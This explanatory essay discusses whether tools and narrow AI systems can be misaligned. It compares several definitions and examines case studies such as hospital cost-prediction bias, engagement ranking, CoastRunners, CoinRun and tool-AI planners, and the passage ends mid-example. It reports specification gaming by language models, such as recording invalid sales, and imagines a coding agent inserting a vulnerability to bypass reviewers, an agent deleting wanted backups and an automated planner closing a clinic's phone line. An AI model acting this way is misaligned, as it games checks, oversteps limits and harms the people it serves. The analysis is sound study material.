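In the third definition, Leonard Dung calls a model aligned if its goals, its values or the objective function it optimises correspond to those its designers want it to have. A program without goals could therefore be aligned if it optimises the objective function its designers want. Dung defines a misaligned model as one that isn't aligned. He is defining the term for AI models, but if someone applied his definition to hammers, they would count as misaligned, as they would under Christiano's remark in the interview.

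These definitions also differ over whose wishes count. Christiano refers to an operator, Dung to designers, and Ngo and Bales to a human perspective. Suppose a social media company wants clicks because it sells advertising, and its ranking program gets them by showing users posts they later regret reading. The program may be aligned with its designers but misaligned with its users.

### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

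Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). By this they mean AI that can match the most skilled people at a wide range of mental work. They distinguish four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally has the AI cause harm against the developer's wishes, for example by helping to attack critical infrastructure.
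- **Misalignment:** the AI "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". For example, it gives answers that it knows are wrong but that survive the checks of human overseers.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without knowing that it will. An AI that runs a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it. People might gradually hand over so many political and economic decisions that they lose control.

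Dividing risks this way is useful because different causes call for different safeguards. A developer can guard against malicious users by restricting access to the model, training it to refuse harmful requests, and stopping thieves from copying it. For a misaligned model, the developer can improve oversight during training and, in case that fails, treat the model like an employee who may be disloyal, monitoring it and limiting what it can access. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing a system before relying on it, deals with most mistakes. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions. Shah and colleagues add that these areas overlap and do not cover every risk.

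Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly, although the word suggests a machine that understands what it is doing. In their more precise version, an AI's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. It is enough if researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect the factor, even if the system can't report it.

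The reason for a failure is extrinsic when it lies in the AI's surroundings. For example, an AI that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. But if a chatbot praises weak arguments because the user likes them, the reason is intrinsic, since part of the model tracks what the user likes. A system can count as acting knowingly even when it is sincerely mistaken. Shah and colleagues imagine a trading system that is rewarded for profit and penalized only when somebody catches it trading on inside information. Training might lead it to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, but Shah and colleagues would still call the system misaligned.

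They also include programs that disproportionately reject loan applications from minority groups, where some part of the program changes its evaluation according to the applicant's group. By the same reasoning, the hiring program that learned to mark women down is misaligned if its developers wanted it to be fair. It may have no goals, and it doesn't need to experience prejudice to be misaligned. Shah and colleagues compare this kind of knowledge to a person's unconscious biases.

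This breadth complicates their explanation of the four areas. Their diagram summarises misalignment as "the AI is an adversary", but a biased loan program won't hide its bias or try to escape supervision, so treating it as a disloyal employee would achieve little. Other safeguards against misalignment, such as checking which factors influence its decisions and correcting its training, would still be useful.

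Misalignment can also be difficult to distinguish from a mistake when an observer sees only the system's output. Shah and colleagues class it as a mistake when an AI system fails to recognise sarcasm and seriously suggests adding glue to pizza so that the cheese sticks. But if a probe showed that the model had detected the sarcasm and that training had taught it to ignore such signs, the same advice would come from an intrinsic reason.

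### Alignment as a measure of behaviour

Baum defines a system's alignment by the proportion of its behaviour, in the relevant situations, that is consistent with a chosen standard. The standard might come from morality, the law, safety or the user's intentions. If p is this proportion, the system's alignment is f(p), where f is any strictly increasing function. For example, a shopping robot that follows its owner's wishes on 95% of occasions is more aligned with those wishes than one that does so on 90%, regardless of how either robot works internally.

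A system can be perfectly aligned with one standard, such as morality, and still do badly by another, such as usefulness to its owners. Baum imagines that philosophers discover the correct moral theory and engineers build it into every robot. A family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, but the robot never returns, because the theory requires it to dig wells for the world's poorest people instead.

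A system may also get an acceptable result by an unacceptable method. In another of Baum's cases, Peter asks his AI assistant to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant, and it gets one by threatening the manager. Baum would say that the assistant is aligned in outcome but perhaps not in execution. If Peter approves of threats, it may be aligned with him in both respects and still violate everyone else's standards.

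Baum's definition covers "artificially intelligent agents", a phrase he uses broadly. Such an agent is a computational system that perceives its surroundings, processes information and acts to achieve goals with reasonable success, without needing continuous commands. It may be a narrow system built for one task. Baum describes one as "a tool with some technical autonomy", so he doesn't think that being a tool rules out being aligned.

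Baum's measure doesn't distinguish bad aims from incompetence. If a robot brings carrots instead of crackers because it can't tell them apart, it has failed to meet its owner's wishes, so it counts as less aligned. Christiano would say that the robot was trying to do the right thing and needed to get better at telling the two apart. Baum's measure is easier to apply when a system's motives are unknown, but an engineer can learn more from Christiano's about what needs fixing.

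### The trained objective and the acquired goal

Christiano thinks it is a mistake to avoid the difficulty about motives by assuming that a system's goal is whatever its developers trained it to maximise. Evolution shaped human beings for reproductive success, but it would be wrong to say that people are motivated to have as many descendants as possible, since many of them use contraception.

Assessing alignment means comparing what people want, what the training rewards, and what the finished system aims at, if it aims at anything. When the rewards differ from what people want and the system exploits the difference, this is usually called "specification gaming". Thorstad gives the example of an agent rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes that visibly needed water. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. The agent did well by the objective it was trained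 on, so the fault was in the objective.

In "goal misgeneralisation", a system acquires a goal that fits its training but leads to unwanted behaviour elsewhere. Thorstad's example is an agent trained to open chests with keys. It came to value collecting keys as well as opening chests, and in places with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. The agent acquired the wrong goal even though its training objective was what the engineers wanted.

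Both can happen together. Shah and colleagues imagine a program that writes code for human reviewers and earns rewards according to how many of its changes the company adopts. The reward is a poor measure of code quality, since reviewers miss subtle faults. If the program also acquires the lasting goal of getting its changes adopted, it may later use wider permissions to insert a vulnerability that lets it bypass the reviewers.

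The program that ranks posts could be trained on the wrong objective, such as clicks, without acquiring any goal. Someone who defines alignment by acquired goals would then have nothing to assess. Dung's definition includes objective functions, so someone using it could compare the objective the engineers used with the one they wanted.

Shah and colleagues describe misalignment as a property of the AI system itself, which researchers can assess by examining the model, but it seems to depend also on what the system's developers wanted. Examining the ranking program might show that it favours posts that make people angry, but not whether its developers wanted that. Two companies could run identical copies, one to sell advertising and the other to keep citizens informed, and only the second would have reason to call its copy misaligned.

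### Whether tools can be misaligned

The claim that tools cannot be misaligned usually rests on an argument like this:

- A system can be aligned or misaligned only if it has goals, which may match or conflict with what somebody wants.
- Tools have no goals.
- Therefore tools can be neither aligned nor misaligned.

The first premise fits the definitions of Christiano and of Ngo and Bales, but it conflicts with two broader ones. Dung's definition allows an objective function in place of a goal, and Shah and colleagues' covers the biased loan program. One could reply that these broader definitions stretch the word, and there are good reasons to prefer a narrow one. Christiano prefers his because broader definitions bring in problems that he considers much less urgent and likely to need totally different techniques. Studying a loan program may also teach a researcher little about whether an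 AI might deceive its overseers.

But a definition that divides up research well doesn't show that tools are safe. If "misaligned" doesn't apply to the bottle factory, neither does "aligned", and the owner is still bankrupt. The argument becomes misleading when people add that any harm not caused by misalignment must be misuse, because even on a narrow definition, mistakes and structural risks can cause harm without a malicious user.

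Whether the second premise is true depends on what "tool" means. If a tool is anything people use to bring about results, the premise is false, because a farmer's donkey has goals and a company can use a software agent as a tool. If a tool is by definition something without goals, the premise is true, but then nobody can know that an AI system is a tool without finding out whether it has goals.

Checking each part of a system separately may not show whether the whole has goals. Carlsmith imagines a company that replaces its chief executive with a set of programs. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, and another produces plans that the first predicts will do well. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks for further programs. None of these programs needs to be trying to make money within the law,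 but together they plan how to do it.

Carlsmith also conjectures that training a sufficiently sophisticated system on a task that doesn't seem to involve goals, such as predicting text, could produce planning inside it without its designers realising. He cautions that earlier claims about which abilities a task requires have often been wrong. If this can happen, trying to build a tool without goals doesn't guarantee that the result will have none.

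### Applying the definitions to the four examples

The table shows whether each definition allows us to call a hammer, a thermostat, a program that ranks posts or a software agent aligned or misaligned. A "yes" means the terms apply, not that the system is misaligned. Several definitions were not written with hammers or thermostats in mind, so some answers are extrapolations.

| Definition | Hammer | Thermostat | Ranking program | Software agent |
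|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: trying to do what the operator wants | No: it isn't trying to do anything | Probably not: it can't recognise an operator or learn what she wants | Doubtful: it may only predict clicks | Yes: it takes requests and works towards meeting them |
| Ngo and colleagues: goals that are undesirable to humans | No: it has no goals | Doubtful: the dial setting may not be a goal of its own | Only if training has given it a goal | Yes, if its changes of plan show that it has goals |
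| Carlsmith: unintended behaviour due to problems with objectives | No: it has no objectives | Probably not: it doesn't plan | Doubtful: the faulty objective may belong only to the training | Yes: it may choose actions that serve the wrong objective |
| Dung: goals, values or objective function match what designers want | No: it doesn't optimise anything | Doubtful: it corrects the temperature, but nobody trained it on an objective function | Yes: its objective function may not be the one its designers want | Yes: its goals or its objective function may be wrong |
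| Shah and colleagues: harm for intrinsic reasons that designers wouldn't endorse | No: it contains no information that could predict the harm | Probably not: what it misses, such as an open window, is outside it | Yes: its training on clicks may cause harm that its developer didn't intend | Yes: it may act against wishes that it has information about |
| Baum: proportion of behaviour that meets a standard | No: it doesn't perceive or act | Borderline: a digital one senses and acts unaided, but its only goal is a setting | Yes: people can compare its rankings with a standard | Yes: people can judge both its results and its methods |

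None of the six definitions applies to the hammer, and all of them can apply to the software agent. They differ most on the ranking program, because its trained objective is easy to find but any acquired goal is hard to find. None of them mentions consciousness, so they would still differ even if everyone agreed that the program had no experiences.

Even when the word applies, a system may be misaligned under one definition and not under another. The software agent that frees disk space by deleting backups its user wanted to keep is again an example. Christiano would call the agent aligned if it believed she no longer needed the backups and was trying to help. By Baum's measure, the deletion counts against the agent's alignment with her wishes, whatever the agent believed. For Shah and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the reason for the harm is intrinsic to the agent, as it would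 be if training had rewarded freeing space by any means. They would call the deletion a mistake if her wish to keep the backups was recorded only on a note on her desk.

### What it means to need alignment

Someone who asks whether a tool "needs alignment" may want to know whether the concept applies to it, whether it is dangerous, or whether alignment research methods would make it less dangerous. These questions can have different answers. A hammer with a loose head is dangerous, but the concept of alignment doesn't apply to it, and it needs a new handle rather than alignment research.

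A misaligned system may pose little danger. Thorstad points out that a system would have an undesirable goal if it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. He argues that those who expect a catastrophe need to show that AI systems will be much more misaligned than this, for example by giving far too little weight to whether people lose control of their future.

As a reason for doubt, he describes asking the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. This shows that a model can recognise a terrible plan when somebody describes one, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do midway through a long task, when nobody has pointed out what is wrong with its plan.

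The bottle factory is the opposite case, because it is clearly dangerous but people dispute whether it is misaligned. The owner could program the factory to maximise profit rather than output. That would correct its objective, which is a large part of what alignment researchers try to do. He could also make sure that somebody can stop the line in time, which is ordinary engineering. He would need both remedies whether or not anyone agreed to call the factory misaligned.

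Alignment methods can therefore be useful for systems without goals, but they don't help with every danger. Under the principle of "informed oversight" that Shah and colleagues propose, overseers can rule out misalignment if they know everything the system knew when it produced an output and are correct to endorse that output. Overseers of the loan program might discover that it responds to an applicant's ethnicity and retrain it. But suppose an AI designs a new chemical compound with destructive properties that could not have been predicted from anything in the AI or its training. Its overseers could know everything it knew and still approve the compound, so they would also need to test the compound under safe conditions.

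Better alignment can increase the danger. Baum imagines terrorists controlling CritIs, an AI designed to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It works exactly as intended. Making it follow the terrorists' wishes more faithfully would help them do more damage.

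## How narrow AI systems fail and how they are misused

Invented examples such as the bottle factory include only the facts their inventors needed, but with real narrow systems, researchers often have to work out afterwards what the system was optimising and who had wanted something else. They have done this for a hospital program, a social network's ranking algorithm and two game-playing agents. Nobody had misused any of these systems. A drug-discovery model shows what deliberate misuse of a narrow system could look like.

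### Predicting cost instead of need

American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are expensive, so many hospitals use software to decide which patients to offer them to. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial tool of this kind. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

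The program used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict what their care would cost the following year. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically flagged patients with scores in the top 3% for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone in the top 45%.

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Yet the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Both can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Possible reasons include trouble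 getting to appointments, less trust in doctors, and discrimination.

An example with invented figures shows how this can put two patients in the wrong order. Suppose care costs $2,000 a year plus $1,500 for each chronic condition, but $1,801 less in total if the patient is Black. Ann is white and has four conditions, while Beth is Black and has five.

- Ann's cost: 2,000 + (4 × 1,500) = $8,000
- Beth's cost: 2,000 + (5 × 1,500) − 1,801 = $7,699

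A program that predicts both costs perfectly will rank Ann above Beth, so if one place is left, Ann will get it even though Beth is sicker. If Beth had a sixth condition, her predicted cost would be $9,199 and she would rank first. Cost therefore rises with illness, but not closely enough to compare people who receive different amounts of care. More training data would not help, because the predictions are already perfect.

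Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the real cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list by replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share to 46.5%, but the simulation relied on records of how ill people turned out to be, which are not available in advance. The researchers also trained new programs on the hospital's data, which showed a smaller but more realistic improvement. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the program predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

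The maker of the original program repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the program used the same inputs and training method but predicted a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The fault was therefore mainly in the objective. Training had produced an accurate predictor of cost, and nothing suggests that the software had aims of its own. The objective was not obviously foolish, since one reason for running these programmes is to save money. In the researchers' trials, the 3% of patients ranked highest by the cost predictor accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the 3% ranked highest by the predictor of chronic conditions.

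*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* spreads the blame more widely, suggesting that data scientists may not have foreseen what the proxy would do, compliance teams may not have known how to check for it, and doctors may not have realised that a low score could reflect poor access to care. It also cautions that the finding may not apply beyond one medical centre, although the maker found the same pattern in national data.

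Doctors could correct the scores but changed little. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can't easily notice a pattern that took tens of thousands of records to establish.

### Engagement and what users say they want

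It is harder to say what a social network's ranking should achieve. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as whether a user would reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how this kind of ranking changed what people saw. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed, then asked each user about both sets, mixed in random order.

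The researchers reported each difference as a number of standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47) and were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24 each). They also left readers feeling somewhat worse about those opponents (0.17).

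Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices very slightly higher than the most recent tweets (0.06). They liked only its political tweets less (0.18). Engagement was a tolerable proxy for what users said they wanted in general, but a poor one for what they wanted to read about politics.

Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each user's tweets by whether the user said they wanted to see more like them. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It also had fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. So what people say they want is also an imperfect proxy if the aim is a less hostile public debate. A variant that used hostility to break ties between equally popular tweets avoided much of this problem.

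The study measured reactions to individual tweets at one point in time. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating twenty tweets in a row is unlike ordinary scrolling. The effects also may not last. Milli and colleagues note that an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, in which researchers followed users for up to three months, found no significant effect of ranking on how hostile people felt toward political opponents.

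Twitter may still have got what it wanted, since its own experiments had shown that ranking by engagement kept people on the site longer. Milli and colleagues claim only that the algorithm is "not aligned with users' stated preference for tweets".

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) had already proposed treating recommender systems as a case of the alignment problem, which they define as making an AI system's behaviour accord with the values of its "principal", whoever it acts for. They consider the principals of a recommender system to be its users, its designers and society as a whole.

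Their earliest example of "recommender misalignment" is clickbait. When companies ranked items by how likely people were to click on them, they rewarded attention-grabbing headlines regardless of the quality of the articles. Some then measured how long readers stayed on a page before coming back. Later, companies paid people to label examples of clickbait and trained programs to recognise it, which worked better.

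Stray and colleagues complain that companies deal with such problems one at a time, usually after they have spread. They add that a remedy can cause a new problem. For example, rewarding time spent in an app may reduce clickbait but encourage addiction. Designers are also more likely to notice problems that affect people like themselves. Stray and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, showing users a summary of what they watched over the past month and asking whether they are happy with it. That would help with users' own regrets, but it would not settle what to do when users, the company and everyone else want different things.

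### A boat that never finished the race

Games avoid some of this uncertainty, since people mostly agree on what winning means. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used those points as the reward because they assumed that a high score meant a good race.

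The program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way round the track. The program still scored an average of 20% more than human players. The training had worked very well, and the fault was in the reward.

This is specification gaming. DeepMind (2020) explains it as a hazard of reward shaping, in which designers reward a learner along the way as well as at the end. One safe method, potential-based shaping, assigns a value to every position and rewards the change in value as the boat moves. In the simplest version, the boat loses whatever it gained by moving forward when it goes back, so driving in a circle earns nothing. In CoastRunners, however, the boat could earn points from the same targets on every lap of the lagoon.

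*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* examines how far a designer can rely on an imperfect reward. It compares a true reward, which measures what people want, with the proxy used in its place. The pair is hackable if some change in behaviour increases the proxy reward while reducing the true one. If the system can choose its actions with any probabilities, every pair is hackable, apart from trivial cases in which one reward never varies or both rank all behaviour in the same way. If the system has only a finite set of policies to choose from, there are always some non-trivial pairs that are not hackable.

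This is a reason to restrict what a narrow system can do. A boat limited to three routes to the finish could not have reached the lagoon. But the result shows only that a safe proxy exists, and a designer still has to find one.

### An agent that ran past the coin

A system can also learn to do the wrong thing from the right reward. In CoinRun, a platform game, the player starts at the left of each level and avoids monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually went past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

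Langosco and colleagues contrast the CoinRun failure with a wrongly specified reward. The boat scored highly on its reward, but the CoinRun agent scored badly on its reward in the new levels. During training, going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, so training did not favor one over the other.

The agent might also have been heading for the wall at the end. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it is difficult to say what the system as a whole was aiming at.

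The fault was in the training levels. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of them made the agent miss it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in new levels.

The fault can lie in the agent's own aims only if the agent has aims. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using Orseau and colleagues' method for comparing agent and device explanations of a system's behaviour. A system's goal has misgeneralised if it earns little reward in new surroundings and an agent explanation still predicts its behaviour better than a device explanation does. When Langosco and colleagues tested this on a small grid, a path that led reliably to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, while one that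 got stuck had a probability of about 7%. They did not test it on CoinRun, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex surroundings.

In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a policy that simply moved right got it in 55.50%. The agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so the rule "go right and don't die" might describe it as well as any goal does.

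Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the top right-hand corner during training. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), by other researchers, found that the network sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese. It also found that parts of the network tracked where the cheese was, so the network had learned something about the right goal as well as the wrong one.

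Observers can also easily misidentify an agent's goal. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied agents that seemed to prefer objects of a particular shape. The preference depended on which of the image's colour channels (its red, green and blue components) each agent happened to use to detect its target. Someone who only watched these agents would have expected them to keep choosing by shape when the colours changed.

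More recent work finds that learned preferences are at least fairly consistent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, some of them in two stages with a different shape in each. They then gave each agent choices between pairs of objects, including some unlike anything in its training. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, so an engineer who knows only about an agent's most recent training may misjudge what it will do.

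*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) recommends training agents to minimize their worst-case regret instead of maximizing their average score. Regret is the difference between what an agent could have earned and what it did earn. If the coin is worth 10 points and is somewhere unusual in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always misses it there still averages 9.99, so training on the average does little to correct the mistake. The regret in that level is the full 10 points, so under the paper's method the mistake counts fully even though the level is rare.

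Specification gaming also occurs in language models. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models eight tasks in which unwanted behaviour could earn a high score. In one, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, it had to summarise an article whose file was empty, and it had information that the checking program tested little more than the format. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the tasks at least some of the time. In four pairs of openly available models, the version with more reinforcement learning on reasoning problems gamed the tasks 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor. Explicit instructions not to exploit the task substantially reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it.

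Researchers designed these tasks to be exploitable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of earlier studies, describes the evidence on such behaviour as consistent but weak. According to the review, the studies show well enough that models can behave this way, and the main uncertainty is whether they would do so in natural conditions.

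### A drug-discovery model with its scoring reversed

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* an experiment with AI software they used to search for new medicines. The software proposed molecules and scored them, normally penalising those it predicted would be toxic. As a thought experiment about security, the researchers reversed this penalty, and the software proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. They made none of them, so the experiment did not establish how many would have been dangerous or how hard they would have been to produce.

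In this case, the training was sound, and the system optimised the objective its users had chosen. Nothing in the software represented its purpose of finding medicines, or would have made it treat the new scoring differently from the old.

Reversing the scoring was misuse if misuse means using software against its purpose, but it wasn't misuse by Google DeepMind's definition, because the people who did it had developed the system and were trying to warn others. If someone had stolen the software and done the same thing to poison people, it would have been misuse by both definitions, even though the program would have run the same way.

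### What ordinary engineering terms cover

Engineers can describe most of these failures without mentioning alignment. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls the fault in the hospital program "label bias", which means training a model to predict a biased proxy instead of what people care about. The term suggests the remedy, which is to predict something else. It has also led to practical tests, such as the method in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, which identified the distorted cost measure from the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

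The boat race is a clear case of a wrong specification. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm and near-harm from AI. It lists the boat race under safety failures and limitations, and has a separate category for malicious actors and misuse.

The term "error" is less helpful, because an engineer who measured only errors would have found little wrong with the hospital program or the boat. The hospital program predicted costs accurately, and more accurate predictions would not have helped Beth. The boat scored higher than people did.

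Engineers can explain the CoinRun agent's failure by distribution shift, which means that conditions in use differ from those in training, or by the agent's reliance on a coincidence in its training data. But these explanations would apply equally to an agent that jumped into the lava as soon as a level looked unfamiliar. Langosco and colleagues want a separate term for agents that remain competent, because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong thing can do more damage than an incompetent one.

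Ordinary terms fit Twitter's algorithm least well. It had no obvious error, and the specification may have been right for the company. "Conflict of interest" is probably the nearest everyday description, but no one can tell from it which part of the software to look at.

### Whether to call narrow systems misaligned

Calling a system misaligned also means comparing what it does with what somebody wants. The hospital program and the boat both passed the tests their makers had set, and someone had to ask whether those were the right tests. An engineer who asks this about patients' costs may learn to ask it about clicks. Alignment researchers have developed methods for learning people's values with more advanced systems in mind, and Stray and colleagues hope these methods will be useful for recommenders now.

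These cases also resemble the ones that worry alignment researchers most. A language model that records invalid sales is doing much the same thing as the boat in the lagoon. If we call the model misaligned, it is hard to see why we should not call the boat misaligned merely because it is simpler.

One objection to calling these systems misaligned is that people may imagine the system has intentions, and blame the machine when the fault lies with whoever chose the target. The AI Incident Database lists the AI as the main cause of the boat incident, but the program did what its reward encouraged, and the researchers say they had misjudged the score. A company that had chosen a convenient proxy might welcome the word "misaligned", since it makes the failure sound like a difficult scientific problem. Yet Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that the biases such proxies cause can be fixed by choosing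 better labels, without any new statistical technique.

The word "misaligned" can also be applied too broadly. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* mentions that some failures of image classifiers can count as goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a program learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them and so misses a cow on a beach. Saying that it competently pursued the goal of finding grass adds nothing to saying that it relied on the background. If "misaligned" applies to every program that learned an unhelpful pattern, it no longer distinguishes a problem that better photographs would solve from one that requires monitoring what a system is trying to achieve.

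These objections are stronger against the bare statement that a system is misaligned than against the more specific statements in the best studies. One can say that the hospital program's target did not match the aim of helping the sickest patients, or that Twitter's ranking did not match what users said they wanted to read about politics. Both statements specify what failed to match and whose wishes were involved, without implying that the software had a goal. For CoinRun, it is enough to say that the agent behaved as if it were trying to reach the end of the level, leaving open whether it was.

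Refusing to call narrow systems misaligned is also reasonable. But the hospital staff were not misusing their software either, so guarding against bad actors would not have moved Beth up the list.

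## Whether a general AI system can remain a tool

The hospital program could only predict costs, and staff decided what to do with its scores. Some researchers have hoped to build far more capable systems that work the same way, suggesting how to cure a disease, for example, while people make every decision. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known proposal in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied how to give powerful AI systems safe goals.

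### A route planner for every problem

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a tool. The program considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of his critique, he argues that a general AI system could work the same way. It might misinterpret a question, but because it would have no overarching "want", nobody would have reason to expect it to trick them deliberately.

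Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs with the same first step. Both use a fixed body of data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then explains the action to the user, along with its likely intermediate results and the other actions that scored well. The agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can build either a tool or an agent. He thought this was possible with nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its candidate answers with their scores instead.

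He contrasted this with an "oracle", which the Institute's writers described as an agent shut in a box and allowed only to answer questions. An oracle has goals that its keepers must contain or get right, whereas Karnofsky's tool would have none. He thought such a tool should be the "default picture" of how general AI would work.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, answered that the phrase "just make suggestions" does not specify a design. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) lists four parts of the planner that nobody had explained how to build. These parts would work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without examining every possible one, and explain the result to the user. An agent would need most of these parts too, so he expected the tool to require much of the same safety work.

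The part of the system that finds plans already complicates the comparison with a route planner. Programmers can calculate exactly what any sequence of turns does to a Rubik's cube, but Yudkowsky pointed out that they still could not compute the shortest solution for every cube. On harder problems, a planner will offer whichever good plan its search method finds, so two planners that judge plans by the same criterion may give very different advice.

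The criterion can also go wrong. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks a planner for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The planner replies that he will certainly die of it soon, and he kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the planner instead scores answers by how well things turn out for the patient, it may tell him something false because believing it would benefit him. If it scores them by how happy he will be, the highest-scoring answer may be one that persuades him to take drugs.

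Karnofsky could reply that the planners in these examples all choose what to say by the effects of saying it. Google Maps instead scores routes by what would happen if someone drove them. In a planner like that, frightening the patient would not improve a plan's score. But the same problem arises when the planner has to explain a complicated plan. It must choose among many possible explanations, so it needs a standard for a good one, and the obvious standards refer to what the reader will come to believe.

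People must also be able to check the answer. A chess computer can recommend moving a pawn, but the full reason for the move may be a search through billions of positions. Yudkowsky imagines a planner that supplies a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer. Nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as the planner predicts. Scientists could make the protein and test it, as they do with their own ideas. Testing works less well for a plan that people can try only once, such as a reform of the banking system.

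### One planner, read and then run

An invented example shows how much depends on what happens after the planner has finished. A clinic has 400 names on its waiting list. The manager asks a planner which action would shorten the list most in a week, and it predicts the following:

| Action | Names removed | People removed who still need care |
|---|---|---|
| Open on two evenings | 30 | 0 |
| Phone everyone to ask whether they still need an appointment | 45 | 0 |
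| Text everyone and delete those who don't reply within a day | 110 | 85 |

The planner ranks the text messages first. The manager reads the last column, rejects that plan and asks her staff to make the phone calls. The list falls to 355. The criterion is poor, but it does no harm because she knows what the waiting list is for.

Suppose the clinic connects the same planner to software that can send messages, edit the list and control the phone system. The software carries out the top-ranked action every Monday.

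1. In the first week, it texts everyone and deletes the 110 people who don't reply. The list falls to 290.
2. Most of the people left answer texts within a day, so the planner predicts that repeating the action would remove only ten names. Cutting the deadline to one hour would remove 90. The software does this, and the list falls to 200.
3. Sixty of the deleted patients phone to get back on the list, which rises to 260. The planner now predicts that closing the phone line would keep more names off the list than anything else would, so the software closes it.

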